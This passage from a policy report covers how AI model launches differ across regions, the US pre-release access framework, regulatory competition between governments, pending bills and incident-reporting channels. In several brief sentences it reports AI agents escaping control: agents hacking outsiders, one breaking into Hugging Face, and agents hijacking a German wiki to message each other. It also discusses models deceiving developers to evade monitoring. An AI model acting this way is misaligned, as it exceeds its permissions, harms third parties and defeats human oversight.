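| Moonshot's Kimi K3, open weights | By August 2026 | Anyone | – | No limit |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | A limited set of organisations | Paying users, over the following days | Hacking ability |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | Paying users and API customers | – | None given |

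Mistral is French and Moonshot is Chinese. Neither needed to choose a country for its launch, because both published their models' weights.

A company may hold back a single feature instead of a whole model, as OpenAI did in Europe with deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports. MSPoweruser blamed Europe's regulators for the wait in *ChatGPT's Deep Search is yet to come to Europe*. The table may omit some regional differences because companies don't always publish the details. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-6.1 Terra state that what a subscriber can use depends partly on region, but they don't list the regions.

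Meta restricted Llama 4 in the EU by withholding a licence rather than a service. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) dates the first two models to 5 April 2025. Both could process images as well as text, and Meta's use policy granted no rights in models with this ability to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. They could still use products that others had built with the models. In 2024, according to The Decoder, Meta said it would keep an earlier image-processing Llama model out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

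A licence does little to stop misuse of an open-weight model because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A European bank would probably obey Meta's terms for fear of a lawsuit, but a European criminal could download a copy and ignore them. Excluding the EU therefore reduced Meta's legal exposure there but did little to protect Europeans from misuse.

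### Why Europeans waited

GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others had different main causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product. The total seems to count a model once for each market where it was delayed or not released, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to roughly 68.

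Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Meta, for example, wanted to train on its European customers' data, but European authorities objected to its doing so without the customers' explicit consent. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. Meta had the highest rate of delays and non-releases, about 26% of its models in the EU and 15% in the UK.

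The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, which makes the comparison between them the most informative part of the study. GovAI attributes the EU's extra delays to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. If that is right, regulators can influence launch dates without a change in the law, much as notified bodies applied the same Directives with different degrees of care.

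The attributions rely on public sources, including companies' own explanations, and a company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it for a delay. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) raised this possibility about the delay of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices. Apple cited concerns about the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that could force it to open its systems to rivals, but Taylor Wessing found the link between those concerns and the delay unclear. GovAI's sample does not include Apple's features, and competition law does not appear as a significant cause of delay in that sample.

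Safety rules are the closest parallel to device approval. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model, but its data included only the first ten months of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. Regulators could not enforce those duties until August 2026.

The little evidence since then points the same way. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of the data they trained a model on. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* could not find one for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI had already released worldwide. The Lab accepts that the summary for a smaller GPT-5.6 model, Luna, might legally cover Sol too. If it does not, OpenAI released Sol in Europe without the required summary, whereas a company worried about the Act might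 have kept the model out of Europe.

Small firms report a bigger problem than GovAI's percentages suggest. ACT, a trade association for app developers, reports that six in ten small technology firms in the EU and UK face delayed access to frontier models. It estimates an average loss of €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm. Both sets of figures can be right, because if each release independently had an 11% chance of arriving late, a firm that wanted eight models would have about a 61% chance of waiting for at least one. But ACT campaigns on these rules, and firms' estimates of their losses from delays are hard to check.

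### Five places instead of one

An implant has to be where the patient is, so the first country to allow it exposes its own patients to the early risk, whereas a remotely served AI model can be used in several countries at once.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 specialised processors at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company is based in San Francisco. Customers reach the model through OpenAI's own service or through Amazon's cloud, whose data centres may be in other states or countries. The first outside users may be in yet another place, and OpenAI's staff can use the model before they do.

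A training site brings a country construction work and demand for electricity, while a headquarters brings salaries, profits and legal power over the company. Data centres that run the finished model bring investment and may give nearby users faster replies. A country can get all of these benefits without having the first users, who gain only earlier access.

In the two-country model, hosting the launch was worth 24, and a government always gained by dropping its safety test if it bore less than 12% of the harm. If developers can serve both countries within days of each other, being first might be worth only 2. The threshold then falls to 1%, and few large countries would gain by dropping the test. A government might still loosen its rules to attract a headquarters or a data centre, but it would then be competing for investment rather than for first release.

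Where a company puts its European headquarters can also decide which regulator it faces. Under the EU's "one-stop shop", one national authority takes the lead on a company's data processing across the EU. Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's use of personal data. ActuIA reports that a court in Rome overturned the fine in early 2026 because Ireland's regulator had become OpenAI's lead privacy authority in February 2024. A developer could therefore choose its regulator by choosing where to put its European base, as device makers chose notified bodies. The Italian case does not show that OpenAI picked Ireland for leniency, and the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

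Export law also fits remote access badly. When a foreigner sends a question to an American server, the weights stay in the United States and only the answer leaves. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examines whether giving foreigners access counts as an export. The Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release, and answers the model has not yet produced are at most potentially accessible. The Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled items. The government nevertheless used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, so developers had to take the possibility of such controls seriously.

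### The American access framework

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave security agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", mainly their ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

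The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance.

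The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although people often shorten the rule to "30 days before release". A developer that gave the government access on 1 March could open the model to partners on 31 March and to everyone else in late April, almost two months after the government first got access.

The arrangement built on earlier cooperation. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department evaluate models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

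Before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview went to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

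OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was complying with the request because this was the strongest path to broad availability within weeks. It objected to making the process a long-term default, saying that the process kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". The model became generally available on 9 July, according to Notebookcheck, and Techopedia reports that OpenAI expected the worldwide rollout to take 24 hours. Altman said the company had planned an open launch for 26 June, so the request delayed public access by 13 days.

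The White House completed its AI framework in early August but refused to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. Some in the industry feared that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process (Semafor). A developer that cannot read the American rules will find it hard to compare the United States with other places to launch.

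### Licensing in practice

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues from the sequence of events that this amounts to licensing in practice. The order disclaimed licensing on 2 June. Ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Conner thinks OpenAI's consent meant little after it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

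Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order is in practice an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating something more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration had.

The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, sees more continuity and describes the order as a formal version of what the industry already did. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners in April, before the order existed. In September, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) links that decision to the model's hacking ability. OpenAI wanted businesses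 to have time to fix vulnerabilities before a wider release. A developer might therefore choose a phased release even if no official asked for one.

The GPT-5.6 case is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. It waited for approval, which is the central feature of a licence. But an ordinary licence has published criteria and usually a right of appeal, and OpenAI had neither. It is unclear from the record what would happen to a company that refused. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of that one release, but because the framework is secret, it is hard to know how far the description applies to later ones.

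### A stricter country, or a preferred one?

For an American developer of a closed model, whose weights are kept private, the framework makes the United States stricter without making any other country more attractive. A device maker that found the FDA too demanding could go to Europe first, but OpenAI could not have avoided the June request by launching GPT-5.6 in Paris, because the government had power over the company wherever its customers lived. Under the framework, the government also gets access before any other trusted partner, foreign or American.

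The same process can give American customers access first. The Foundation for American Innovation said that GPT-5.6 appeared to have gone first to a small set of US companies. Even two weeks of early access is valuable to trusted partners that use a model to find weaknesses in their own software, because they can fix them before criminals get the model. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as partners, and in October Conner still listed sharing with them as an open question.

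Europeans had to negotiate for access to frontier models. In May 2026, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who works for OpenAI, offered the European Commission access to a model that could find software vulnerabilities. LaCasse, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, interprets this as OpenAI presenting itself as an alternative while the EU was unsure whether it would get access to other developers' systems. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation is.

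RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warns that American limits could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. American developers are unlikely to lose many customers over a 13-day wait, but they might over repeated delays of unknown length. The framework would not slow Chinese developers, because it relies on companies voluntarily submitting closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an industry adviser who said it was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

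Because open-weight models are exempt, a developer could avoid the review by publishing a model's weights. This would be regulatory arbitrage by legal category, similar to DePuy's use of the 510(k) route for one version of its hip implant. Few developers would publish weights for that reason alone, because they would be giving away the product they wanted to sell. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were also considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models.

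### Keeping a model in-house

A developer can postpone rules that apply only once an AI model is released by limiting the model to internal deployment. The model can still write software and help with research inside the company that made it. Device makers never had this option, because an unsold implant earns them nothing.

Suppose a developer would gain 10 from selling access to a model and 8 from keeping it as a private research tool that rivals cannot use. Without a release test, the developer sells access. If a test costs 3, selling yields only 7, so the developer keeps the model private. A stricter release rule would then reduce public access while leaving the model in use, possibly with fewer safeguards.

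While a developer uses a model only internally, the reports that Europe and California require at release would not yet apply. The American framework has the same gap, because the government's 30-day period comes before a planned release to partners. A developer with no such plan could still volunteer its model, but the order sets no deadline for doing so. California does require developers to assess the risks of internal use, which is the main exception.

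Delaying a model's release does not keep all of its harm inside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model was partly involved in the summer 2026 hacks by the company's escaped agents, and those hacks harmed outsiders.

There is no good evidence that developers have held models back to avoid release rules. OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, but that was before the EU's and California's rules existed. Companies need time to test and improve a model, so a gap between internal use and release is not suspicious by itself. It would be better evidence if the gap grew after a new release rule, and only for models the rule covered.

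### Has any launch moved to an easier country?

No frontier release up to December 2026 has been shown to have moved to a more lenient country. Showing this would require evidence that a developer had planned to launch first in one country and chose another because its rules were easier.

Meta's release decisions come closest to those of medical device makers. Its models reached Americans first and Europeans later or not at all, and Meta blamed European rules. But Meta is an American company and would almost certainly have launched at home first anyway. European rules reduced the number of countries in the launch without changing where it started.

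The gap between the EU and the UK is better evidence that enforcement affects access, because none of the four companies is based in either place. Across 375 models, the EU had roughly 15 more delays or non-releases than the UK, mostly because of differences in privacy enforcement and not because the UK required fewer safety tests.

A clearer case of competition for first deployment would be a European or Chinese developer launching in the United States before its home market, or an American developer releasing a model in London or Tokyo while Washington was still reviewing it. OpenAI could have done the latter with GPT-5.6 but waited 13 days instead.

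## Have governments loosened AI rules to attract developers?

A government that fears losing AI developers may loosen its rules before any of them moves a launch abroad. This would fit the arbitrage account if the government weakened a safety rule for frontier models to attract or keep their developers. Governments eased several AI rules in 2025 and 2026, but few of those changes fit that description.

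Governments can also compete by abandoning a planned rule. This is sometimes called regulatory chill, and it is harder to observe than a repeal because the law stays the same.

### The American reversal on frontier safety

The clearest case of a government dropping a frontier safety rule came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training and share the results of safety tests. Trump did not replace this with a similar requirement.

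The Trump administration's stated reason for loosening AI rules was that safeguards threatened "American technological leadership", according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

It is much less clear that the repeal was meant to attract developers. Most of the leading ones were already American, and the administration was worried about competition from China, whose companies were very unlikely to move to the United States because it had dropped a reporting duty. Lancieri and colleagues interpreted American deregulation as a signal to investors. This is plausible, but investors can fund companies and data centres without affecting where a model first reaches users.

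The loosening did not last. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. By June it had ordered the access framework and used export controls against Anthropic. If fear of losing developers had driven the repeal, the same fear should have made officials hesitate to take those steps.

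### Washington against the states

In 2025 Congress came close to passing the first federal law to stop states from regulating AI. On 22 May the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters argued that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. A Senate committee then made compliance a condition of federal broadband funding, according to *The moratorium fight continues*, by the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The moratorium failed at the start of July after Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes.

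President Trump tried again to override state AI laws, this time without Congress. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). In December he issued an executive order that sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard and prepared legal challenges to state laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray thought the legal theories likely to be used in those challenges could face significant obstacles in court (*Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also resisted federal preemption, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

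In an early success for the administration, a federal judge stayed Colorado's AI law after the Justice Department supported a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *The Framework Newsletter 05.05.2026* (2026). But the law was about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the stay did not change frontier safety rules.

In Congress, supporters of preemption had to make more and more concessions. In early June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits, according to Trahan's office in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

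The draft was stricter than the state laws in some ways and looser in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a "critical safety incident" no longer had to involve actual harm, so developers would have had to report some near misses. But the definition left out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The draft also exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from duties that state law applied to them. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws.

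In late July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). Obernolte's office said the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules and keep the United States the global leader in AI (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

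Federal preemption of state AI laws can raise or lower safety standards, depending on what replaces those laws. An equally strict federal law would protect people just as well and save developers some paperwork. The failed 2025 moratorium would have removed protection because it included no replacement for the state laws.

Preemption also differs from European countries' competition for certification work. A single federal rule ends competition between states, because a developer gains nothing by choosing one state over another.

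### California and New York ask for less than they might have

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act made the rules stricter, since neither state had a frontier safety law before 2025. But both laws are weaker than earlier proposals, which companies had warned would drive businesses away.

California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have made developers liable for "critical harms" that their models caused or materially enabled. It would also have required developers to include a way to shut a model down completely, and required cloud companies to monitor customers developing AI. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing open models.

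Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he pointed out that California was home to most of the world's leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. The following year Newsom signed SB 53, which contains none of the three requirements above.

New York also loosened its proposed AI rules. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill "an eviction notice" for the state's AI startups. The bill's sponsors replied that it covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models, which few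 startups have. New York dropped the ban when it rewrote the law to match California's.

These cases may be examples of regulatory chill, but the same compromises could have come from doubts about the original bills or from ordinary lobbying. CSIS finds an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The leading developers already did this voluntarily, so such laws gave them little reason to leave.

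### Europe postpones some duties and enforces others

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It went ahead with the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

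The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed rules cover systems used in areas including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

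The EU's official reasons for the changes were mainly practical. The law firm CMS cites delays in technical standards, guidance and setting up national authorities. Without standards, companies would have had to comply with rules whose details were unclear. The EU also wanted to reduce the regulatory burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a wider simplification of digital law, so concern about competitiveness probably played a part.

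The Omnibus tightened other rules. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. It also gives the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, significantly more supervisory power, according to Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026).

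The EU became able to enforce its duties on frontier models in August 2026, within a week of the Omnibus taking effect. A government competing for frontier launches would have postponed those duties. Model developers may still sell more in Europe, because banks that face fewer rules on AI credit scoring may buy more AI, but this does not lower the safety standard for frontier models.

### Britain's missing bill, and three governments that advertise light rules

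Britain is the best example of competition holding back a frontier safety rule. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful models. Ministers planned to make companies submit those models to the body now called the AI Security Institute for testing, which is currently voluntary. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the government had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, and that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Britain still had no such law in December 2026.

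This account came from unnamed Labour sources, and ministers may have had other reasons, such as a crowded timetable or uncertainty about what to require. But it links a specific frontier safety rule to a fear of putting off AI companies, a link that is missing or weaker in the other cases. The government was competing for investment and had little to gain from being first to get new models, because British users were already getting the leading ones on the same day as Americans.

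Japan's government says it wants to make the country the most AI-friendly in the world. In May 2025 Japan passed an AI law under which companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no fines. Japan had previously relied on voluntary guidelines, so the law was a small step towards regulation.

Singapore also relies on voluntary frameworks and offers companies tools for testing their systems. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has no frontier safety law and has focused on computing capacity. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

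None of these three governments had a binding frontier safety rule to loosen. The Abu Dhabi project also had little to do with such rules. The UAE could offer energy and capital, and the project depended on American permission to export advanced chips. Hosting the data centre also doesn't mean that AI systems will launch first in the UAE.

Governments have also loosened planning rules for data centres. Britain created "AI growth zones" with faster planning approval, and Trump ordered quicker federal permits in July 2025. Governments made these concessions to compete for investment. The changes affect neighbours, the power supply and the environment, but not what a developer must test before releasing a model.

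### Threats to leave

The best-known threat by an AI developer to leave a jurisdiction came in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He said within days that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company has continued to serve European customers since the Act took effect.

By 2025 companies were relying more on a different warning, about international competition in AI. Abiri reports that OpenAI, in its March submission to the White House, described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said in its submission that policy decisions would determine the outcome of the "global AI competition". A government that believes strict rules will let China win has a reason to loosen them even if every American developer stays.

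Meta came closest to carrying out a threat when it withheld its image-processing Llama models from the EU. But it kept selling other services in Europe. GovAI recorded no further delays by Meta there in early 2026, even though Meta had refused to sign the code of practice.

Moving headquarters would do little to free a developer from these rules. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A developer would have to give up its European customers to escape the Act, and its Californian customers to escape SB 53.

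The profit a developer would lose by leaving California is high compared with the penalties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. For example, a developer that makes $200 million a year in profit from Californian customers would lose as much by leaving as by paying 200 maximum fines a year, and it could avoid the fines by complying.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no large developer appears to have left the state or withheld a model from its residents because of it. This is good evidence that a modest law does not drive developers away. A more demanding law might, but no state has tried one. New York's law was not due to apply until January 2027.

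Warnings about regulatory arbitrage often lack examples. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 article by Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University, argues that developers facing burdensome audits might move to countries with fewer rules, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. It does not name a developer that has moved for this reason.

### Would loosening the rules work?

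Abiri argues that a country gains little by weakening safety rules to win the AI race. The opposite belief, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", rests on three assumptions: that the lead a country gains by moving faster will last, that regulation slows developers considerably, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

Abiri disputes all three. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country could give up its safeguards for a lead that disappeared within about a year. Well-designed rules may slow companies less than politicians fear, because they reduce uncertainty about what is allowed. Abiri cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

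Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first. Later it could help small groups build biological weapons, and in the long run developers might rush to deploy systems nobody can control. If every government accepts these risks to get ahead, all of them end up more exposed and none keeps its lead. The prisoner's dilemma in the two-country model has the same structure.

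Supporters of lighter rules reply that a country with strict rules loses its industry and its access to new technology. Europe's delayed releases support the point about access, but the delays resulted mostly from privacy enforcement rather than frontier safety rules, which are still new and mild.

A short lead can also be valuable, as it is for defenders with early access to an AI model that can hack. Even a brief delay matters in AI. If a developer's best model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of that time. Factories operate for decades, so research on environmental rules may be of little use in estimating how much such a review would set a developer back.

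The rapid spread of AI abilities also weakens the case for one country regulating alone. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, an American safety rule cannot hold back a dangerous ability for long. It can still make American models harder to misuse and less likely to escape their developers' control.

Abiri's argument is strongest against dropping rules that take developers little time to follow. The reporting duty that Trump revoked in January 2025 was one such rule, so removing it could have given the United States hardly any lead. The argument is weaker against relaxing a long compulsory review, which would take developers more time.

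### American bills that would tighten the rules

By December 2026, the main proposals in Congress were for much stricter frontier AI rules. Hashim and colleagues compared three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Trahan |
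| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Outline published on 19 November |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors include Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

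The MONITOR Act would be the closest American equivalent to the FDA's premarket approval. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes an earlier Senate bill, from Mark Warner of Virginia, that would set up a framework for testing models before deployment. Warner introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

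State laws helped push the federal proposals in this direction. After Illinois lawmakers voted for compulsory outside audits, Hashim argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that no federal deal could offer less. Each stricter state law strengthened safety advocates' position in Washington. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. All three bills let states go further, but the revised FRONTIER Act lacks binding standards.

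Some of the pressure came from the industry. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, said the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". A company may want a federal law partly to replace several state laws, so Schiff's statement does not mean the companies would support all three bills.

These bills are strong evidence that American politicians are not competing to weaken frontier rules, but they have not yet protected anyone. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump's repeal of Biden's order, by contrast, took effect immediately.

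### Which changes fit the arbitrage account

| Change | Effect on frontier safety rules | Sign of competition for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Removed reporting duties | Weak: the stated aim was American leadership |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Would have blocked state rules, but failed | Weak: supporters feared losing to China |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Added duties, fewer than first proposed | Possible: companies had warned of departures |
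| EU duties for general-purpose models | Added duties, enforceable from August 2026 | None |
| Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | Left model duties in place | Weak: part of a wider competitiveness effort |
| Britain's delayed bill | Kept testing voluntary | Moderate: ministers reportedly feared putting companies off |
| Japan's AI law, May 2025 | Added a law without fines | Strong, but aimed at investment and adoption |

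Britain fits the arbitrage account best, although it abandoned a planned rule instead of repealing an existing one. The American repeal weakened a frontier safety rule, but there is little sign that the government feared losing developers to another country. None of these governments appears to have changed its rules to get a model to its own residents first.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest severity, with a mean score of 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments did nothing new. But the definition covered both AI developers and "state-like actors", so the result cannot show whether the experts worried more about competition between companies or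 between governments.

A US federal rule can bind two American developers that are cutting their testing to beat each other, but in a race between American and Chinese developers it binds only the American side, and the government may fear losing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides.

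## How a harmful AI release is detected and reversed

Surgeons, patients and joint registries could all notice a failing hip implant. With a frontier AI model, the developer usually has the best record of what the model did, and outsiders may hear of a problem only if the developer tells them or a victim discovers it. In December 2026, outsiders could learn of a problem in six main ways.

| Channel | What it covers | Who receives it | Deadline | Do other countries learn of it? |
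|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Non-EU governments only under a confidentiality agreement |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | The law does not provide for it |
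| Developers' monitoring | Suspicious activity by users or models | The developer's own staff | None | Only if the developer tells them |
| Outside evaluators | Faults found in tests or investigations | The developer, and often the public | Agreed with the developer | Yes, if the evaluator publishes |
| Public incident databases | Mostly incidents in the news | Anyone | None | Yes |
| Lawsuits | Alleged harm or lawbreaking | A court | Often years | Yes, through public filings |

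### What developers have to report

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes harm such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report the incident along with possible corrective measures, according to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Deadlines depend on the harm. According to the law firm BCLP, providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

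Developers that signed the code of practice must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety. Signatories must also monitor news reports and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report problems. Meta did not sign, so it must meet only the Act's vaguer deadline.

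OpenAI has used this channel at least once. In the spring of 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly.

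California's reporting duty is narrower and covers four kinds of incident, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The first two, theft or alteration of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which California State Assembly analysts describe as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

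A Californian report only has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. State officials may pass the reports to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. From January 2027 the state must publish anonymised totals once a year. A foreign regulator relying on those totals might wait almost a year to learn that an incident had happened, and would still not know which developer was involved.

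### What the other channels can see

A developer that serves its model remotely can monitor all its customers for misuse at once, which no implant maker could do. Anthropic kept data from customers of its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days to study *jailbreaks*, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. But these records show what people asked for and rarely what happened next, so a fraud victim, for example, does not appear in them.

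Outside evaluators do most of their work before release. They can show what a model is capable of and how well its safeguards work, but they do not monitor its users afterwards.

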